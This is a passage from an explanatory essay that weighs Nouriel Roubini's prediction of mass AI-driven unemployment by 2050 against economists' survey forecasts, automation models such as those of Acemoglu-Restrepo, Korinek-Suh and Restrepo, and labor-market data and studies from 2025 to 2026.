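| | Starting value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation rate | 62.6% (2025) | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
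| Unemployment rate | 4% (2025) | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Press reports give either 54 or 55 percent for participation in the rapid scenario in 2050, probably because the median was 54 among AI experts and 55.0 among economists. The superforecasters' median was 54.6. The AI experts expected higher unemployment, at 8 percent. On wealth, AI experts and economists both forecast 80 percent, while superforecasters forecast 75.

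Because aging would lower participation even without AI, Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expected 59.2 percent participation in 2050. They attribute the difference of 4.2 percentage points, or about 10 million people, to AI. Annual participation in the United States was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of the wealth in 1939.

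In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the labor share to fall from 55 percent to 45 percent by 2050. They still thought the median household's income would rise, from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. They expected many people to change occupation, with skilled trades and industry shrinking to 8 percent of the labor force and care and service work growing to 57 percent.

### Roubini and the economists on one scale

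The share of adults who have paid work reflects both labor force participation and unemployment. If 55 percent of adults are in the labor force and 6 percent of those are unemployed, about 52 percent of adults have work. The table below uses the present participation rate for Roubini.

| | Participation | Unemployment | Adults with paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in 2026 | 62% | 4% | about 59% |
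| Economists, 2050, overall | 58.3% | 5% | about 55% |
| Economists, 2050, rapid AI | 55% | 6% | about 52% |
| AI experts, 2050, rapid AI | 54% | 8% | about 50% |
| Roubini, 2050 | 62% | 80% | about 12% |

Of every 59 adults who work today, 52 would still have work in the economists' rapid scenario and 12 in Roubini's. In the rapid scenario, machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, well before Roubini expects AGI, so slower technology cannot explain the difference. The economists were imagining a labor market in which such machines had existed for about 20 years.

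The survey's respondents seem to expect employers to be slow to use the machines. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, would assist with 62 percent of working hours in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. It would be strange for more than a third of work to go on without it if the machines were as cheap and reliable as the scenario specifies, and some respondents may have stayed close to historical figures because they did not quite believe the description. But many had considered reasons for expecting slow adoption. In written explanations of their growth forecasts, economists most often pointed to uneven and delayed adoption, and drew on the history of electricity, cars and personal computers.

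There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives an 80 percent range of 45.5 to 61 percent for the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts, they found about a 14 percent chance that participation would be below 45 percent in that scenario. The economists gave the rapid scenario itself a 14 percent chance, so the probability that it happens and participation falls that low is about 2 percent. Even then, with 6 percent unemployment, as many as 42 percent of adults could be working, over three times as many as in Roubini's forecast.

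### What has happened since the survey closed?

AI has advanced quickly since February 2026. The moderate scenario for 2030 includes AI finishing five-day programming jobs, and by November models were finishing tasks of about that length in METR's tests. But the scenario also requires AI to do almost all such jobs as cheaply and reliably as a person. Its requirements for robots look much further off than those for code.

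Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI is improving. In the April and May survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate. Before it closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what both groups expected by the end of the year. If that length has since doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

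Opinions on AI's wider importance have changed less. The same survey measured it on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The economists would probably give the rapid scenario a probability above 14 percent today, but that alone would change their labor forecasts very little. If they became certain of that scenario and kept their views about its effects, their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3 to 55 percent. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in AI therefore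 cannot by itself bring their forecasts near Roubini's figure. They would also have to lower their estimates of how many workers employers will want once highly capable AI exists.

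## If machines could do most work, would most people be out of work?

Economic theory gives some support to Roubini's view that employers would want few workers once machines can do most work, but it supports his fears about wages more strongly than his forecast about jobs.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a framework for automation that many economists use. In it, a job is a bundle of tasks, and employers give each task to people or to machines. Staff at a veterinary clinic, for example, answer the phone, write up notes, read X-rays, hold the dog still and operate.

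If software at a veterinary clinic answers the phone, writes the notes and reads the X-rays, a visit might need 40 minutes of staff time instead of 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of work the displacement effect. But visits also become cheaper, so more owners bring their animals in, and the clinic needs more people to hold dogs and operate. Owners who save money at the vet spend some of it in restaurants and shops, which also need more staff. This added demand for workers is the productivity effect. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, such as advising owners about readings from a heart monitor in the dog's collar. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and find that it always raises both the demand for labor and the share of income that goes to workers.

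Demand for labor falls when displacement outweighs the other two effects combined. At the clinic, visits have to rise by half to keep the staff as busy as before. Across an economy, total wages equal output multiplied by the labor share. If automation lowers the labor share from 60 to 45 percent, total wages fall unless output grows by at least a third.

Mediocre machines can therefore be worse for workers than highly productive ones. A self-checkout replaces cashiers but barely lowers the price of groceries, so it creates little new demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

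Roubini predicts that machines will be so productive that the economy in 2050 will be about three and a half times its 2030 size. Total wages would then shrink only if labor's share of income fell from about 55 percent today to below 16 percent. If total wages held steady and a fifth as many people shared them, each would earn about five times as much as before, and millions of displaced workers would want those jobs. Eighty percent of workers would stay jobless only if labor's share fell almost to nothing or the remaining work were beyond most people's abilities.

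New tasks have kept appearing, but their pace is less dependable than optimists often assume. InvestSMART's *Will robots take all our jobs?*, an Australian investment site's reply to an early Roubini column, argues that growing economies have always created more jobs than they destroyed, and gives website designers and fitness instructors as examples. That fairly describes the past two centuries. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo broke down US data, they found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation was displacing workers faster, new tasks were creating less work for people, and productivity was growing more slowly.

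### Why people might keep working

Even a machine that is better than people at everything can't do everything at once. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo made a similar point about trade between countries. Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or settle 40 customer complaints in an hour, while a person can draft 1 contract or settle 10 complaints. The system is 20 times as fast as the person at contracts but only 4 times as fast at complaints.

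If a company has 40 complaints to settle, the system can settle them in an hour, but the company gives up the 20 contracts the system would have drafted in that time. Four people can settle them in the same hour, and the company gives up only the 4 contracts they would have drafted. The company therefore gets 16 more contracts by leaving the complaints to people, who have a comparative advantage in that work.

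In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the same idea with ants in place of people. Some argue that a much more capable being would still trade with the ants because it has other uses for its own time.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee that the pay will cover the rent. A person who settles complaints for an hour frees 15 minutes of the system's time, so the company will pay at most a quarter of the system's hourly cost. That limit is $20 an hour if the system costs $80 an hour, and $1 if the cost falls to $4.

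BigGo Finance presents the "Jevons paradox" as the main argument against Roubini's prediction. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same could happen to legal advice or software, depending on how much demand rises when prices fall. If the price of a vet's visit falls by a third, the clinic hires if visits double but lays people off if they rise by only a tenth. In farming, demand grew too little to preserve jobs. Americans eat more than they did in 1900, but farms employed about 40 percent of workers then and employ under 2 percent now.

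The paradox also depends on the cheaper service still needing people. The efficient engines still burned coal, but if software and robots handle the entire visit, twice as many visits will require twice as many machines and no more staff.

Bank tellers illustrate both possibilities. In *The AI Threat*, Roubini relates the well-known version of their story, from a talk by David Autor, a labor economist at MIT. Cash machines sharply reduced the number of tellers a branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and gave the staff more productive work. Tellers kept their jobs for decades because the machines took over only some of their tasks. Their numbers have since fallen steeply, as customers began to bank by phone and no longer needed to visit branches.

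People may keep some jobs because customers or voters want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. If there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even after machines could technically do everything. Chess shows that the preference is real, since people still follow human champions long after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it may not employ many people, because very few players make a living from the game. Care, teaching and hospitality matter far more for employment, and nobody knows how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were gentler and never got tired.

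The Adam Smith Institute's *Dr Doom's doom-loop*, a reply to Roubini's book from a British free-market think tank, argues that mass joblessness cannot be a problem, because ordinary people won't need jobs if they can consume what the robots make, and will all have work making things for one another if they can't. The second half of this argument has some force, since a barber and a baker shut out of the robot economy could still trade haircuts for bread. But the baker needs flour, an oven and a shop, which all require land or energy. If the owners of robots want the same land and energy and can pay more, people shut out of the robot economy may be unable to make even what they make today.

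### Why they might end up like horses

The economist Wassily Leontief drew the best-known comparison on the pessimistic side when he likened workers to horses. In a 1982 *Scientific American* article that Roubini quotes at length, Leontief warned that machines, which had long been replacing muscle, had begun to take over the functions of the human nervous system, and that human labor might lose its place as the main factor of production.

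Railroads at first increased the demand for horses, because goods had to be hauled to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose to about 26 million in the 1910s. Then trucks and tractors took over the hauling as well, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left. Roubini's inverted J-curve has the same shape, with a boom in jobs before the collapse.

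Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work when trucks replaced them. A horse could always have pulled something and saved a truck a trip, but that work was worth less than the cost of feeding and stabling the horse. The same could happen to people if machines become cheap enough. But unlike horses, people can learn new jobs and own the machines, and they buy most of what an economy produces. They also vote, though that affects redistribution more than employers' demand for their work.

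Korinek and Suh model this worry. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs almost none, whereas walking over rough ground needs a lot. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Tasks also complement one another, so the economy can't make up for too little of one with more of another, just as a restaurant can't make up for too little washing up with more cooking.

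At first this helps workers. Machines get through their own tasks quickly, the tasks that only people can do hold everything else up, and employers pay well for them. Workers stay scarce in this sense as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and Φ (phi) the fraction of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labor. If machines can do half of all tasks, there has to be more capital than labor. If they can do 90 percent, there has to be nine times as much. When there is less, too many people crowd into too few tasks. Some of them then have to do work that machines also do, and the wage drops to what a machine earns for it.

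Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start, and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor. If capital never grew, workers would stop being scarce when machines could do about 82 percent of tasks. Investment postpones that moment but can't prevent it if machines can eventually do every task.

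Two of the four simulated cases reach AGI. Korinek and Suh took the dates for those two from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that AGI might take 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
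| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Roubini's forecast resembles the baseline AGI case, but the bout of automation may fit the evidence on robots better. In Korinek and Suh's description of that bout, AI rapidly automates cognitive jobs and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. If software can do office work many years before robots can do plumbing, wages could collapse and then recover once there is enough capital to make the remaining human work scarce again. A decade of low wages would be terrible for workers, but it would not be the permanent unemployment Roubini predicts. Korinek's plainer account of the model, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), stresses that the result depends on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI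 improves.

Most workers fare worse in some extensions of the model. Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of output. Wages then peak after about 10 years and workers stop being scarce after 25, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do. In another version, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most people's labor loses much of its value. That comes close to Roubini's world of a few winners. In a more hopeful extension, AI also speeds up research, which raises wages along with every other kind of income.

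The model also supports Roubini's answer to the argument that innovation will create new jobs. Korinek and Suh grant that it creates new occupations, but they think these only recombine existing basic mental functions. Writing prompts for an AI system was a new job a few years ago, yet it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. If machines can do each of those, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. This reasoning is persuasive as long as machines can do every task.

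### How pay comes to depend on the price of computing

Under Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage "collapse" is a fall of 64 percent, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. Someone on $30 an hour would end up on about $11. The parameters are illustrative, and pay would then stay flat while the economy grew rapidly. Still, many people would work for $11 an hour if they had no better choice.

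Restrepo (2025) explains in *We Won't be Missed* why pay need not disappear. Restrepo, who is now at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical work, with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, which he thinks probably includes producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. His suggested examples are hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists like himself.

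Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave some of it entirely to people. Restrepo's explanation is that the number of people is fixed while computing keeps growing. If people did all the farming, everything except food would become abundant, and eventually it would become worthwhile to use computers on farms too. People may keep farming alongside them, but they would no longer be essential.

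From then on, a worker earns the value of the computing that her work saves. Suppose a hospital can replace an hour of a nurse's work with $25 worth of computing, including energy and the use of a robot. It will not pay a nurse more than $25 an hour. If nurses earned $20, hospitals would hire them instead of renting machines, and competition for nurses would push the wage back up to $25. If computing gets cheaper or the software uses less of it, the nurse's pay in dollars falls too. In Restrepo's notation, the wage is A × CEU. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing needed to copy the most demanding work a person can do, and A is the output from one more unit of computing.

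Wages do not fall to zero, since more computing always produces more goods. Cheap computing also lowers the price of those goods, so a low wage in dollars may buy a fair amount. Roubini himself expects a massive drop in consumer prices, according to Asia Times. Cheap computing would do less to lower the price of things that computers can't make more of, such as houses in good locations.

Supplementary workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would replace them. A potter may keep her job because her pay is too low to justify using computers in her place. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will stay with people, and if all work turns out to be a bottleneck, machines will do some of every kind. Fortune (2026) overstated the finding when it summarized the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because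 it isn't important enough.

In this model, people can keep their jobs while the labor share falls toward zero. For example, suppose an island produces $100 million a year and pays $60 million of it in wages. Computers gradually raise output to $2 billion, while total wages rise to $70 million. Everyone still works and earns a little more, but the labor share has dropped from 60 percent to 3.5 percent. Almost all the rest goes to the owners of the computers. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world of AGI "we would not be missed."

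Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to the paper, call its predictions striking and note that they concern a world with abundant computing. By Restrepo's figures, that world is still some way off. He puts the capacity of all existing computers at 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all existing computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years. At its average growth rate since 2007, it would take 30 to 40 years. Only then would the labor share have to fall below half in the model. Estimates of the brain's capacity are very rough, but they suggest that even if AGI existed, a shortage of computing could protect workers until around Roubini's date or later.

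Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but his pre-AGI economy has no computing and no other scarce resources. His argument resembles the Adam Smith Institute's. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the rest of the economy must offer them at least as much. He acknowledges that this proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or other finite inputs. Workers today earn more than they would without trucks, ovens and computers, so his result still allows for a large fall from today's wages. Korinek and Suh's model does too, because the wage after its collapse is exactly what workers would earn with no capital at all.

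How suddenly automation hurts workers depends on what is holding it back. If computing is scarce, machines take over gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, firms automate a task as soon as the software works, and the people who did it may suddenly lose much of their pay.

### What would 80 percent unemployment measure?

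In both models, everyone works and wages adjust until employers want to hire them all, so machines can hurt workers by lowering their pay but not by leaving them unemployed. For people to be out of work, something has to keep them from working at the wage on offer. A minimum wage could do this, because an employer who must pay $15 an hour won't hire someone whose work is worth $11. Some people may refuse low-paid work, especially if they have savings or a partner who earns, and others may be out of work for a time while they retrain. Roubini has not explained which of these would keep four fifths of the labor force out of work.

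The unemployment rate is also a peculiar way to describe such a world. Take 100 adults, of whom 62 are in the labor force, and assume for simplicity that all 62 have jobs. Machines then replace 50 of them. If the remaining 12 work 40 hours a week, the group does 480 hours of paid work between them. As in the earlier example of the town, the official figures depend on whether the other 50 keep looking, but also on how people share the remaining work:

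| What happens | At work | Looking | Neither | Participation rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 keep looking | 12 | 50 | 38 | 62% | 81% |
| 45 of them stop looking | 12 | 5 | 83 | 17% | 29% |
| All 62 share the work | 62 | 0 | 38 | 62% | 0% |

In the United States, people without a job generally count as unemployed only if they have looked for one in the past four weeks. For the unemployment rate to stay at 81 percent, 50 people would have to keep looking for work year after year when there were hardly any jobs, and most would surely give up.

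The last row is what John Maynard Keynes hoped for. As Roubini recounts in *The AI Threat*, Keynes predicted in 1930 that technology would sharply shorten the working week and that technological unemployment would be only "a temporary phase of maladjustment". If all 62 people shared the 480 hours, each would work just under 8 hours a week and nobody would be unemployed, though they might not be able to live on 8 hours' pay. So a forecast of how much work machines will take over isn't enough on its own to predict how many people will be jobless.

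### The assumptions Roubini needs

Roubini's prediction depends on machines being able to do new kinds of work about as soon as that work appears. Korinek and Suh assume this in their AGI scenarios. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, by contrast, people can be better suited than machines to new tasks. Autor expects plenty of jobs to remain for very skilled and low-skilled workers, with losses among those in between. He thinks the problem is how good the jobs are and who can get them. Roubini came close to agreeing in 2022, when he wrote, "There will be jobs for people, but who will want them?"

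His forecast also holds only if customers accept machines in almost every occupation. If people insisted on human nurses, teachers, waiters and judges, those occupations alone could employ more than 12 in 100 adults, the most his forecast allows. Korinek and Suh treat reserving such work for humans as a choice societies can make, and Restrepo thinks people could well keep working in hospitality and live performance.

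The least supported assumption is that most people's labor will become worth so little that they stop working. Restrepo rejects the idea that AGI makes human skills obsolete, and the economists in Karger's survey expected only modest unemployment even with very capable machines. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, but that would cause mass joblessness only if there were also a minimum wage, a refusal to work for so little, or something similar. Roubini's other prediction, that labor's share of income will shrink, requires much less. AGI and enough computing power would be sufficient, and Restrepo agrees with Roubini on this.

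## Is AI replacing workers now?

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell that month to 4 percent, its lowest since January 2025. AI probably had little effect on either number. But there is fairly good evidence that some companies are hiring fewer people, especially young people, for work that AI can do.

### The November jobs report

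The government also lowered its estimates of earlier job gains, from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October, according to *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026). Monthly changes in 2026 have ranged from a loss of 156,000 jobs in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. In a country with about 160 million jobs, November's loss of 6,000 is hard to tell from no change.

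*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell for what economists call the wrong reason. About 178,000 people left the labor force in November, and it has shrunk by 1 million in a year. *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports economists' explanation that President Trump's immigration crackdown and the retirement of the baby boomers have left fewer people competing for work. Some economists think the "break-even" rate, the number of new jobs a month that keeps unemployment steady, may now be close to zero. Without this explanation, the shrinking labor force would resemble the version of Roubini's forecast in which people who lose their jobs to machines stop looking for new ones.

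A shortage of workers can't be the whole explanation, because employers would then be bidding up wages. Hourly pay rose by only 3 percent over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years and less than inflation of 3.7 percent, so demand for workers is probably weak too. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, said the country is stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Low hiring makes it hard to find a first job, whether or not AI is replacing workers.

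Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost almost 13,000. These are also not the obvious industries in which to look for AI's effects. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000. Roubini expects this kind of hiring on the rising part of his inverted J-curve. Among the economists Rainey quotes, Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas comes closest to an AI explanation. He thinks slow job growth is becoming normal while productivity growth "takes up more of the slack".

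### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the November total at 75,321, up 71 percent from October. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an account of the same count by the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts, or 28 percent, to AI. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 percent of the total and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

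AI's share grew partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. Government cuts fell by 92 percent, which accounts for more than half of the drop. The AI figure is also small, at about 13,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's. The jump must come from when a few large companies announced their plans, since AI did not become 16 times as useful in a month. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Such a plan can enter the count years before most of the workers leave, and the company may still change it.

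Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also notes that the count records what employers announce and does not independently measure what caused each cut. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2022, or who has lost customers, may prefer to cite AI because it makes the cuts sound strategic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, but he invests in AI companies and so has his own reasons to deny that their products destroy jobs.

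Announcements can also understate AI's effect. If three junior staff leave an accounting firm for other employers and the firm uses software to do their work, it has cut three jobs with no layoffs to announce.

Workers' own accounts are no more reliable. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of the US labor force would be about 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 AI job cuts Challenger has counted since 2023. Workers may not know why they lost a job, and people who never got a first job can't report losing one.

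The spread of AI-attributed layoffs beyond technology companies may be more informative than the total in the Challenger figures. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that the companies citing AI in November included consumer goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their most in any month on record. Technology companies had reasons to shrink anyway after hiring heavily during the pandemic, but that explanation is less likely for insurers. Still, this is one month's figure, and it depends on what employers choose to say.

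### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are better evidence, because researchers can compare workers without asking anybody for reasons. The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It compared occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks, with less exposed ones. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

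Researchers found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. For example, if both groups began with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, the exposed group would now have about 89. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

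The details fit replacement by AI fairly well. Young people's employment fell mainly because companies hired fewer of them, while layoffs and resignations played a smaller part. The losses were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was steady or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their work. Base pay barely changed.

The gap has also grown by about 4 percentage points in 11 months. It was 15 percent on the same measure in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), an account of the revision by the Chinese business site Huxiu.

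Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher borrowing costs hurt some industries more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they account for exposure to higher rates and for remote work, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

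Other checks weaken the result. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of it predates generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, so ADP's customers may not be typical employers. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16 percent relative decline after allowing for whatever else was happening at each firm. In the new version, as Huxiu notes, results that allow for firms' overall hiring depend more on the choice of statistical model. The researchers call their findings early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. AI probably accounts for part of the 19 percent, but nobody knows how much.

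### Denmark's employers

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, examines employers that use AI rather than occupations that AI might affect. It combines an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. For each firm that first used AI in 2023, the researchers estimated its employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far it later departed from that trend compared with similar firms that did not use AI.

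Before 2023, the two kinds of firm followed their trends almost identically. Two years after adoption, the firms using AI were about 6 percent below trend relative to the other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 percent. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at these firms was about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in their other occupations. As in the American study, the firms hired less but did not lay off more people or change wages. The number of staff with less than two years at the firm fell by roughly a quarter relative to trend.

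All of the decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Larger firms that adopted AI moved staff from exposed to less exposed occupations, but their total employment stayed on trend. A big employer may have other work for such staff, while a ten-person design studio that no longer needs a junior designer probably does not. The small firms that shrank employ too few people to affect national employment. Industries with more exposure to AI did lose jobs overall, but Bonin and colleagues could attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to firms adopting AI.

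They do not claim to show cause and effect. Firms choose whether to use AI, and a manager who already plans to stop hiring may adopt it for that reason. The study is still valuable because it reaches a similar result to the American one by a different method, in a country with different employers and labor laws.

In an earlier Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data ended in 2024, before much of the gap at small firms had opened, and they surveyed people who already had jobs. If companies respond to AI mainly by not hiring, such a survey would miss most of the people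 affected.

### Why the studies disagree

If AI is taking over entry-level office work, new graduates should be among the first to suffer. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this with the government's monthly household survey. It compares Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer enrolled in June to August 2026 with the same group in the previous four summers. Comparing summers matters because graduates' unemployment is nearly 2 percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

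They found that graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, to older graduates or to young people without degrees. When they also counted people who want a job but are not actively looking, the rate was nearly 2 points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The two American studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café would not appear among the programmers in the ADP data, but would count as employed in Fairlie and Wu's. Fairlie and Wu's sample also includes many nurses and teachers, whose work is less exposed to AI. And the household survey includes relatively few recent graduates in any month, so a modest rise in unemployment could go undetected. Bonin and colleagues had a similar problem when they repeated their analysis with annual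 company accounts instead of monthly wage records. The margin of error ran from about minus 8 to plus 5 percent, wide enough to hide everything they had found.

The 19 percent gap is also relative, so it can widen because other young people are doing well. For example, if hospitals hire thousands of young care aides, the gap grows even if the number of young programmers stays the same.

The starting date also affects the result. Employers, especially technology companies, hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, so almost any later year looks weak by comparison. Fairlie and Wu used several earlier summers as baselines because the pandemic left no obviously normal year. They count four recent studies, including the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that find sizeable declines for exposed workers, and four that find small effects or other explanations.

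Studies of the whole workforce tend to find the smallest effects. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that Americans' mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet spread, and that part of the change began before the release. But workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workforce, and only some of them are in occupations exposed to AI. The number of young workers in those occupations could fall by a fifth with hardly any effect on the national mix. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that AI has reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs, but not yet by enough to show up in national employment.

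### Warsh's warning

Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh said on November 16, 2026 that AI could lead to widespread job loss (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, Associated Press). He was opening a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco, and spent more time on the risks than he had in earlier speeches.

Warsh described three scenarios. In the best one, workers and owners share the gains and the country stays close to full employment. In another, the economy grows faster than its long-run average, but machines displace some workers and unemployment rises. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes him saying such an expansion could bring "substantial labor market disruption". In the third, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the resulting slowdown puts people out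 of work. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said some other outcome would probably prove most accurate.

Roubini's prediction is an extreme version of the scenario in which the economy grows fast and AI displaces workers. If unemployment reaches 7 percent in 2028, whether that supports his prediction will depend mostly on the cause. Unemployment after a crash in AI investment would be closer to evidence against him, since it would mean that AI had earned less than investors hoped.

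### What to watch before 2031

Given Roubini's inverted J-curve, unemployment of 4 percent neither supports nor refutes his prediction. The shortage of first jobs is only slightly more informative, because it would also be unsurprising if AI had the same effect as earlier office technology, which eliminated most typists' jobs without causing mass unemployment. The studies also measure how employers used AI from 2023 to mid-2026, when it could not do most whole jobs.

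Since Roubini places the collapse in the 2040s, the next five years can test his reasoning better than his date. The most useful test would come if AGI arrives early, because he expects mass unemployment to arrive with it. If AI can do nearly all office work by 2028 and employers still have as many office workers in 2031, he will need to explain why they kept them. If office employment has dropped by a third and the people who left have not found other work, he will have been right about AI's effect on jobs, though it will have come sooner than he predicted.

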